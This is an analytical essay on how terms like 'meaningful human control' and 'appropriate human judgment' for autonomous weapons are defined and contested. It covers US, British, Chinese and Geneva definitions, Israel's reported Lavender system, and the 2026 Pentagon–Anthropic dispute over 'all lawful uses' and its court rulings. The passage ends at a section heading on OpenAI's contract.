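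Suppose an army sends a drone to a square of farmland ten kilometres wide. The drone circles for an hour, looking for one model of enemy tank, and dives on the first match. An officer chose the area, the hour and the model, and can call the drone back by radio, but nobody approves the particular tank as a target. Whether the officer has meaningful control over the attack depends on the definition of "meaningful".

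In 2016 Richard Moyes of Article 36 listed the main elements of meaningful human control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The person using it needs accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the intended result, and must decide close enough to the attack that the information is still accurate. Someone must be able to intervene, and someone must be accountable. For example, an officer using an armed drone should know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank and who is likely to be in the fields that afternoon. That information may still be current after an hour, but it would not be after a week. A radio link does little to help anyone intervene if nobody is watching the drone's camera.

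Article 36 focused on individual attacks because the law of war places duties on the people who plan and decide on them. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh expected civilian harm against the military gain. If one launch order could cover a whole province for a month, the commander would make those judgments once for hundreds of strikes. But Article 36 set no maximum area or time, and it accepted that another adjective might serve as well as "meaningful". It wanted governments to say how much control they thought necessary, which was a sensible way to open a negotiation but left the hardest question to whoever would later apply the term.

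### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States had already chosen different wording in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued on 21 November 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". In 2016, the US mission to the UN described the standard as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

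The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy prohibits neither developing nor using fully autonomous weapons, though news reports sometimes describe the directive as a ban on them. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It sets conditions instead, and the strictest ones apply only to weapons that the department classifies as autonomous.

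Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator" after someone switches it on. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The drone over the farmland is therefore autonomous. If the officer had sent it after five tanks that a scout had just seen on a road, it would have been semi-autonomous.

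Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still pursuing a group that a person selected. The brigade's lawyers could argue that they are, but the longer the search goes on, the more it resembles a hunt for any tank of that type.

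The word "intended" also lets the department classify a weapon by its planned use. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius drone, which can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to strike. Used that way, the Altius is semi-autonomous, but a change in operating procedure could make the same aircraft autonomous. To guard against this, the directive requires commanders to get fresh approval before using a weapon outside its approved category. Outsiders still could not tell which rules applied to the aircraft by examining it.

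### Senior approval and its exceptions

The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The head of research must also approve development, and the head of acquisition must also approve fielding. The officials verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that it will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review.

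The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only "materiel" targets;
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as radio jammers.

The case for exempting ship defences is strong. A crew may have only seconds to stop a volley of missiles, and the missiles have no people on board. But "materiel" means military equipment, which arguably includes a crewed attack boat.

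The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every such weapon.

Everyone who applies these rules works for the department the rules restrict. That is normal for an internal policy, and some of the staff are testers and lawyers whose job is to find problems. But outsiders can see very little of the result. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process. Congress later required notification of waivers in the defence act for fiscal 2026 (AGORA, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*). This will not reveal weapons that the department has classified as semi-autonomous, because they need no waiver.

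### The 2023 update and the overdue revision

The 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that it added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review and a working group to advise on doubtful cases, but no major new limits. The rewrite also added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, included the phrase "human operator". The new definition has only "operator", which changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

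President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026, in a memorandum that also set rules for AI vendors. He gave the department 90 days and required yearly reviews afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). Shanahan, a veteran of earlier Pentagon policy debates, told Breaking Defense that the deadline was realistic if the changes were modest.

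The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the text and kept it internal. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change. Meanwhile, it is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones across the armed forces. The command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

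The department's requirement for appropriate human judgment probably still stands. Trump's order in June treated the directive as current policy, and a defence official cited it later that month in a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a January memo on speeding up military AI had "apparently removed" the requirement.

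The official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". "In the loop" usually means that a human approves each target, but the directive does not use the phrase, and it defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human input. If the official meant only that a person switches the weapon on, the statement is true of the drone over the farmland and of almost any other weapon. Unlike most redefinitions, this one makes the rule sound stricter than it is without changing it.

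Congress may write the department's phrase into law without defining it. As of June, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS noted that the bill did not say what that judgment would involve. If that draft became law, the department would have to follow a statute instead of its own policy, but its lawyers would still be the first to decide what "appropriate" meant.

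### The case against "control"

American officials object to the word "control" partly because soldiers have always used weapons they cannot control after firing. A pilot who launches a homing missile at an enemy aircraft may be unable to steer it or call it back. The shot can still be lawful, because the pilot chose the target, knew how the missile behaved and considered the risks beforehand. On this view, what matters is human judgment about when, where and why to use the weapon. Automation can help carry out that judgment, since a guided bomb is more likely than an unguided one to hit the intended target.

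The US government gave the opposite example in a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva. An operator might control every function of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment if he only pressed a button by reflex whenever the machine recommended a strike.

According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates regularly make three arguments. They say the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, in telling civilians from fighters, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. They also argue that fixed standards could put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them, and that commanders and operators remain accountable whatever the machine does. The institute adds that a system for shooting down drones may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city.

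These are good objections to a rule requiring people to steer every weapon by hand, but Article 36 did not propose such a rule. Its elements would allow the homing missile, which flies briefly towards a target the pilot has identified. They might also allow the drone over the farmland, if the officer knew enough about the drone and the area. The two standards would often lead to the same decision.

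"Meaningful" and "appropriate" differ more in who sets the minimum. An international requirement of meaningful control would give other states grounds to object that a person knew too little or had too little time. "Appropriate" sets no minimum, so the user can always say that a given mission called for little human judgment. Tsotniashvili, one of the experts Small Wars Journal (2026) quoted on the June memorandum, said, "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems." "Meaningful" is ambiguous too, but a treaty would at least give other governments a say in what it meant.

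### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an account of targeting in Gaza that tests both standards. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine about an AI system called Lavender, which rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

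At 20 seconds each, a single officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of those people would have been wrongly marked.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and its information systems as tools for analysts. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

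If +972's sources are right, the practice fails both standards. The officer matches the button-presser in the American paper, and Article 36 had also argued that pressing a button on a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, was not control. If the army is right, the analysts exercised both judgment and control. The disagreement is mainly about what people did, so choosing between "judgment" and "control" cannot resolve it. Records of how long each review took and how often analysts rejected a name would help, but the army holds them. The Lieber Institute treats the press account as evidence that "appropriate" judgment can shrink to nominal oversight in a long war with a huge number of targets. That danger exists even if the account of Lavender is partly wrong, because the pressure to approve names quickly grows with the length of the list.

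Lavender also falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon because, on either account, it helped to produce names and people then sent aircraft to bomb those targets. Under the Pentagon's directive, a guided bomb aimed at a target an operator has selected is semi-autonomous at most. CSIS argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Without such a change, a state could comply with a strict rule on autonomous weapons while a computer chose nearly all the people the state killed.

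### Defining the weapon

A state can also accept a ban and define the forbidden weapon so that nothing it owns qualifies. Britain did something close to this for years. British military doctrine from 2011 held that an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It classed machines that followed programmed rules as "automated", however little their operators did. This let the government promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons while its warships carried guns that could detect and shoot down missiles by themselves. Under the American definition, those guns are autonomous when they run in automatic mode.

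Britain's Defence Ministry drew the distinction because it did not want the public to confuse a missile defence gun, whose behaviour engineers can predict from its rules, with a robot that makes its own plans. But by the doctrine's own account, no machine yet met the test, so the promise ruled out nothing that Britain could have built. In 2018 a House of Lords committee found the definition out of step with those of other governments and asked ministers to change it, which they at first refused to do. By 2022 the government had come to oppose weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

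The old definition, which once excluded every existing weapon, might now cover some. Just Security describes company plans for "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan and carry out multi-step actions. A system that turned a commander's written goal into a plan of attack would arguably understand higher-level intent, as the definition requires.

China instead listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. The weapon must carry enough force to kill, operate without human intervention or control throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once started. It must also kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

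That year China also supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. If a weapon needs all five characteristics to count, the ban would barely constrain China. No sensible army wants a weapon that it cannot stop and that attacks everyone, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Any design with an off switch would be exempt. China said governments should not prejudge emerging technologies in ways that might hold back AI. In 2022 it made its position clearer by separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have these features, from "acceptable" ones that people can stop.

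The Geneva expert group adopted a broader description in September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

| Definition | Deciding test | The tank-hunting drone |
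|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Can it select and engage targets without further operator input? | Autonomous, so it needs senior approval |
| Britain, 2011 doctrine | Does it understand higher-level intent? | "Automated", so outside the promise |
| China, 2018 | Does it have all five characteristics? | Outside, because the officer can recall it |
| Geneva expert group, 2026 | Is it capable of a deadly attack without its operator intervening? | Covered |

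The word "capable" makes the Geneva wording broad. It might cover an Altius that always waits for a human decision, because the aircraft could attack without one. EJIL: Talk! warns that it might even cover separate sensors and computers that could feed a targeting network. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair maintained that the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same thing, but the article doubts this. If the phrase survives into a treaty, governments will have grounds to dispute its scope.

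### The wording in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. In 2023 they asked the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026 but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, the group's chair recalled at a United Nations meeting. SIPRI reported that during the 2025 sessions, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. The draft's main standard, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", combined the nouns that the two camps preferred.

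At the March 2026 session, the American delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. "Good faith" would have worked much like an intent qualifier. An officer who honestly trusted a badly tested drone would have acted in good faith, and might have met the standard without knowing how often the drone made mistakes. Under Article 36's version, not knowing this would itself be a failure of control.

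Paragraph 36 of the draft before the September session specified some of what the standard meant. According to Bonnie Docherty's statement to the session for Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the paragraph included a responsible chain of command; limits on time, area, scale, type of target and number of engagements; assurances that only a human could change the mission; and a way to deactivate the weapon. Docherty urged states to keep all of these elements and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

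The group formally adopted its report on 4 September, though delegates had stopped the clock and met into the next morning. The report includes the word "control" despite American efforts to keep it out. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It refers only to the law of war, where the draft had covered all applicable international law. The cuts removed several of the properties that Article 36 had used to explain "control".

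### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The treaty's members met in November for their review conference to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. JURIST reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons.

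*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, the draft called for a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone seemed able to explain. During the night, "protocol" became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation said he had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

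The final decision gives the expert group until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this "a significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Losing the word "protocol" probably did more damage than losing "negotiate". UN bodies have "elaborated" binding treaties before, including the recent cybercrime convention, but the mandate for that one called for a convention from the start. A protocol would have bound the states that joined it, whereas an "instrument" can be a set of recommendations.

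Russia and the United States weakened the words before anyone had agreed to them, so none of this was redefinition. The other delegations saw it happen and knew what they were giving up. They could have refused the compromise, and they remain free to seek a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold thinks they must. The Senate had no such choice in 1985, when it learned that the executive branch had reinterpreted a missile treaty that senators had approved 13 years earlier.

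If a binding text requires "human control and judgment", a government could later redefine "control" by claiming that a careful decision to launch satisfies both words. The rules of treaty interpretation would make that claim difficult to defend, because it would make "control" redundant. The negotiating record would also show that the United States had opposed the word because it thought "control" required more than "judgment".

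A government that wants a narrower reading of a text can put that reading on the record before the text is adopted. A United Nations transcript shows that, before the group adopted its September report, Turkey's delegate stated that nothing in it should affect states' ability to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities, and asked for the statement to be recorded. Other states may disagree with that reading, but they heard it while they could still object.

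## The Pentagon, Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Unlike the governments in Geneva, which were still negotiating a text, the US military had already accepted two limits on its use of AI when it tried to remove them in late 2025. Anthropic had set these limits on its Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The company allowed these agencies some uses that it denied ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but it always barred "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

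Judge Rita Lin described these limits as purely contractual in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its models. The Pentagon therefore already held most of the authority to interpret the limits.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

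### The last days of February

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of AI, had been trading draft clauses by email since December. Michael called the company's guardrails "just not workable", according to The Next Web (2026), while Amodei pointed out that US law permits domestic surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until the evening of 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

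Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that wording it received overnight came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Earlier drafts had qualified the Pentagon's commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate", according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times* and *The Atlantic*. "As appropriate" would have let the Pentagon decide when a limit applied. On the morning of the deadline, Hegseth's team was ready to delete the phrase.

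The talks then broke down over data. Michael wanted permission to collect and analyse unclassified commercial data on Americans, including location and browsing records. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* also lists search histories and credit card transactions. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, in return for a binding promise not to use Claude on unclassified commercial data. The Pentagon refused. Çıtak (2026) reported in *Anthropic resumes $200 million US Defense Department contract talks* that Anthropic would not delete a clause banning the "analysis of bulk acquired data".

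Much of this comes from unnamed people briefed on the talks, but Michael confirmed the gist. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes him as saying on a podcast that "They didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people".

At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation at 5:14. By that night OpenAI had its own deal, in which it accepted "all lawful purposes" alongside other protections.

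### Purchased data and FISA's definition of surveillance

Anthropic's objection to "lawful" makes sense only if the law permits something that people would call mass surveillance. FISA regulates "electronic surveillance", which it defines in four parts. Three concern acquiring the contents of wire or radio communications. The fourth concerns using a surveillance device, such as a hidden microphone, in the United States to monitor for other information when the police would need a warrant to do so.

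If an intelligence agency buys the Ohio engineer's location records from a data broker, its lawyers can say that it has not conducted electronic surveillance, because it planted no device and intercepted no message. They can say the same of her card payments. Browsing records are a closer call, because a web address can reveal what someone was reading, but the agency still bought them from a company that already had them.

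The Fourth Amendment might still apply. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for commercially available data. The agency had searched purchased location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years.

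Other official accounts suggest that such purchases are common. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence reported in January 2022 that the intelligence agencies were buying a large amount of commercial data. The data covered nearly everyone, and much of it was as sensitive as information that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. The panel's report, declassified in June 2023, recommended that the agencies catalogue what they bought. In December 2023, the NSA confirmed to Senator Wyden that it bought records of internet connections, including ones entirely within the United States, but not their contents.

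The intelligence agencies' 2024 framework for commercial data does not ban such purchases. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI makes these purchases much more dangerous. Before AI, an agency could buy a million people's location records but could not afford enough analysts to study them all.

Some critics overstate how much the law allows. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* imagines an AI that reads every message in a large database and gives each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, and calls this currently lawful. But the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records about how people exercise their First Amendment rights, and defence intelligence agencies need an assigned function before they collect information about Americans. Government lawyers might find a way around both, but mapping the movements of everyone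 near a military base would be much easier to justify.

The meaning of "lawful" can also change during a contract, because the word incorporates by reference every statute, order and regulation that governs the customer. Congress could tighten those rules, which would tighten the contract. But the executive branch can loosen many of them by itself, including Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual. A use that was unlawful when Anthropic signed could become lawful a year later without anyone consulting the company.

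### "Which is illegal"

On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". In the same post, quoted in NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, he asked only for the use of Claude "for all lawful purposes".

Parnell's statement is true if "mass surveillance" means something like intercepting Americans' messages in bulk without warrants, which Wittes calls "wildly illegal". It is false if the phrase covers any monitoring of large numbers of people without individual suspicion. Wittes's examples of lawful mass surveillance include filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon's doors and matching their faces against images of known terrorists. Buying and analysing a city's location records would probably count too.

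If "mass surveillance" means what Parnell meant by it, a ban on it would forbid nothing that "all lawful uses" allowed, and it would be odd for the Pentagon to fight so hard to remove the ban. Hegseth may have objected on principle to any supplier's restriction, even a redundant one. He told Anthropic that vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. But Michael's reported demand for commercial data suggests that the ban also blocked something the Pentagon wanted to do.

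Michael did not consider this surveillance. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet "at mass scale", and that it was "nuts" for one of them to forbid the Pentagon from doing the same. He added that domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's job, because the Pentagon was not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. Any company with enough money can indeed buy the same records, but Anthropic cannot arrest anyone, and defence agencies can pass what they learn to agencies that can make arrests.

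If Anthropic had signed a contract that banned mass surveillance but also permitted all lawful uses, the Pentagon could have nullified the ban by interpreting "mass surveillance" to mean only unlawful surveillance. Anthropic anticipated this and refused, so the two sides argued over the terms before any such contract was signed.

### Voters, soldiers and suppliers

Hegseth argued publicly that the President and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael made a more practical case, describing a drone swarm attacking a sleeping base and a hypersonic missile that left the defenders 90 seconds to react. Anthropic conceded that such cases might deserve exceptions, but Michael said he could not predict every exception a department of three million people would need. He said the company told him to call whenever he needed another one, a claim Anthropic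 called "patently false".

If Michael is right, Anthropic was asking for a great deal of authority to interpret the rules. Soldiers cannot plan around a rule if they have to call the company to learn its scope, and voters cannot remove Amodei if they dislike his answers. Lin, however, found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Because the Pentagon could replace Anthropic, the company had much less than a veto, although replacement takes time and Claude was already part of several military systems.

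The appeal to democracy does not by itself justify "all lawful uses" either. Congress is also elected, and it has passed few limits on what agencies may do with commercial data. Until it passes more, the Pentagon's own officials and lawyers decide under this standard. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that a democracy should not want either the Pentagon or a company to write these rules. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of its autonomous weapons directive, thought the department already had sufficient policies and that the quarrel was mostly about "personalities and politics".

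### Anthropic's own wording

Anthropic was imprecise about its red lines. Its usage policy barred mass surveillance "of Americans". Amodei's statement of 26 February opposed "mass domestic surveillance". The next day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* combined the two and asked for an exception for "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans". The first wording protects an American in Paris but perhaps not a foreign student in Chicago, the second protects the student but not the American in Paris, and the third may protect neither. Agency lawyers notice such differences, and any ambiguity would probably work against Anthropic because it drafted the wording.

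The weapons limit had similar problems. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The tank-hunting drone from the previous section is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but an officer chooses its search area and can recall it, so it might fall outside Amodei's definition. Wittes asked whether Anthropic would really object to Claude running missile defences, which aim at machines but can kill people with falling debris. He also suspected that the Pentagon did not currently want to use Claude to power any weapon that the limit covered.

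Amodei objected to these weapons only because current models were too unreliable. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, pointed out that this left room to support them later, according to The Decoder. She thought AI companies generally kept their usage policies vague to preserve their leaders' flexibility, which would mean Anthropic had its own reasons not to define its terms.

The reported clause on the "analysis of bulk acquired data" was better drafted because it specified an act and a type of data. It would have covered searches of a file the agency already owned, which Wittes's proposed definition would not. But it might still have been open to redefinition. In US intelligence policy, "bulk" means acquired without selection terms, so an agency that bought the records of every phone seen near one mosque could say it had used a selection term. An agency that paid to search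 a broker's database without copying it could deny that it had "acquired" anything. The full clause may have dealt with these points. The Intercept (2026) noted that the falling-out depended on a contract hidden from the public, and sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

Anthropic's offer on FISA data is also hard to reconcile with its stated concern for privacy. The NSA could have used Claude to read the engineer's emails to her colleague in Lyon if it had collected them under Section 702, but it could not have used Claude to map her movements from purchased location records. Emails are often more private than movements. The best defence of the offer is that Congress has authorised Section 702 and a court reviews it, whereas almost nobody outside the executive branch supervises the purchases.

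### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Michael nevertheless told Amodei by email the next morning that "we are very close here". They did not reach an agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin held that the company did not meet the definition. She also held that the government had violated the First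 Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. Her ruling set aside the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic, but did not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude.

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation required no bad motive. Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the Pentagon could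 not use old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. "Manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and she thought it covered only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. Her reading seems more natural, since a company that openly refuses a contract term has not manipulated anything. Katsas had a stronger argument that future versions of Claude would reflect Anthropic's choices, but that is true of every AI company and its models.

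The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin pointed to officials' words about Anthropic's "arrogance" and to the timing, a day after Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refusal itself, which the First Amendment did not protect in this case. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, noted that Lin left open whether a company's limits on how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech.

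Neither court had to decide what "mass surveillance" meant. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling affects who gets to define such terms, because it makes disagreeing with the Pentagon riskier. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force.

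### The June 2026 memorandum

While the cases were pending, Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which their staff depend. They must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade such a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

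Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may well apply it that way, but the memorandum never mentions usage policies or "all lawful uses". Its key term is the "capability to prevent use". If that means a technical capability, such as a remote off switch, Anthropic's two limits would comply, because Lin found that the company had no such switch. If it includes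 a contractual right to forbid a use, almost any red line would violate the policy. Agencies will be the first to decide which meaning applies, and a vendor that guesses wrong could lose its contracts.

The memorandum also forbids the agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It defines eleven terms, including "steerability" and "robustness", but not "surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance repeats existing law. "Unauthorized" adds a little, since it would cover an analyst who ran a lawful search without permission, but the agency can grant that permission. If the agency's lawyers do not regard searching purchased records as surveillance, the ban does not cover it.

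EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the civil liberties language as "lip service". In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz was more positive about the memorandum's insistence that commanders and agency heads answer for how their staff use AI, though he doubted that people would trust this White House to apply it. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the memorandum left open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. He wanted Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute. A statute would be harder for a later President to repeal, but unless it also defined "surveillance", the agencies would still be the first to decide what the ban covered.

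## The surveillance and weapons clauses in OpenAI's Pentagon contract

On 28 February 2026, the day after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced that its own agreement protected three red lines. The military would not use OpenAI's models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a few paragraphs of the contract, and the company added two sentences on 2 March after protests from users and staff. The full contract is still unpublished, and a definition elsewhere in it, or a rule about which clause prevails, could change what the published paragraphs mean.

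The published text begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The limits on surveillance and weapons follow.

### The February surveillance clause

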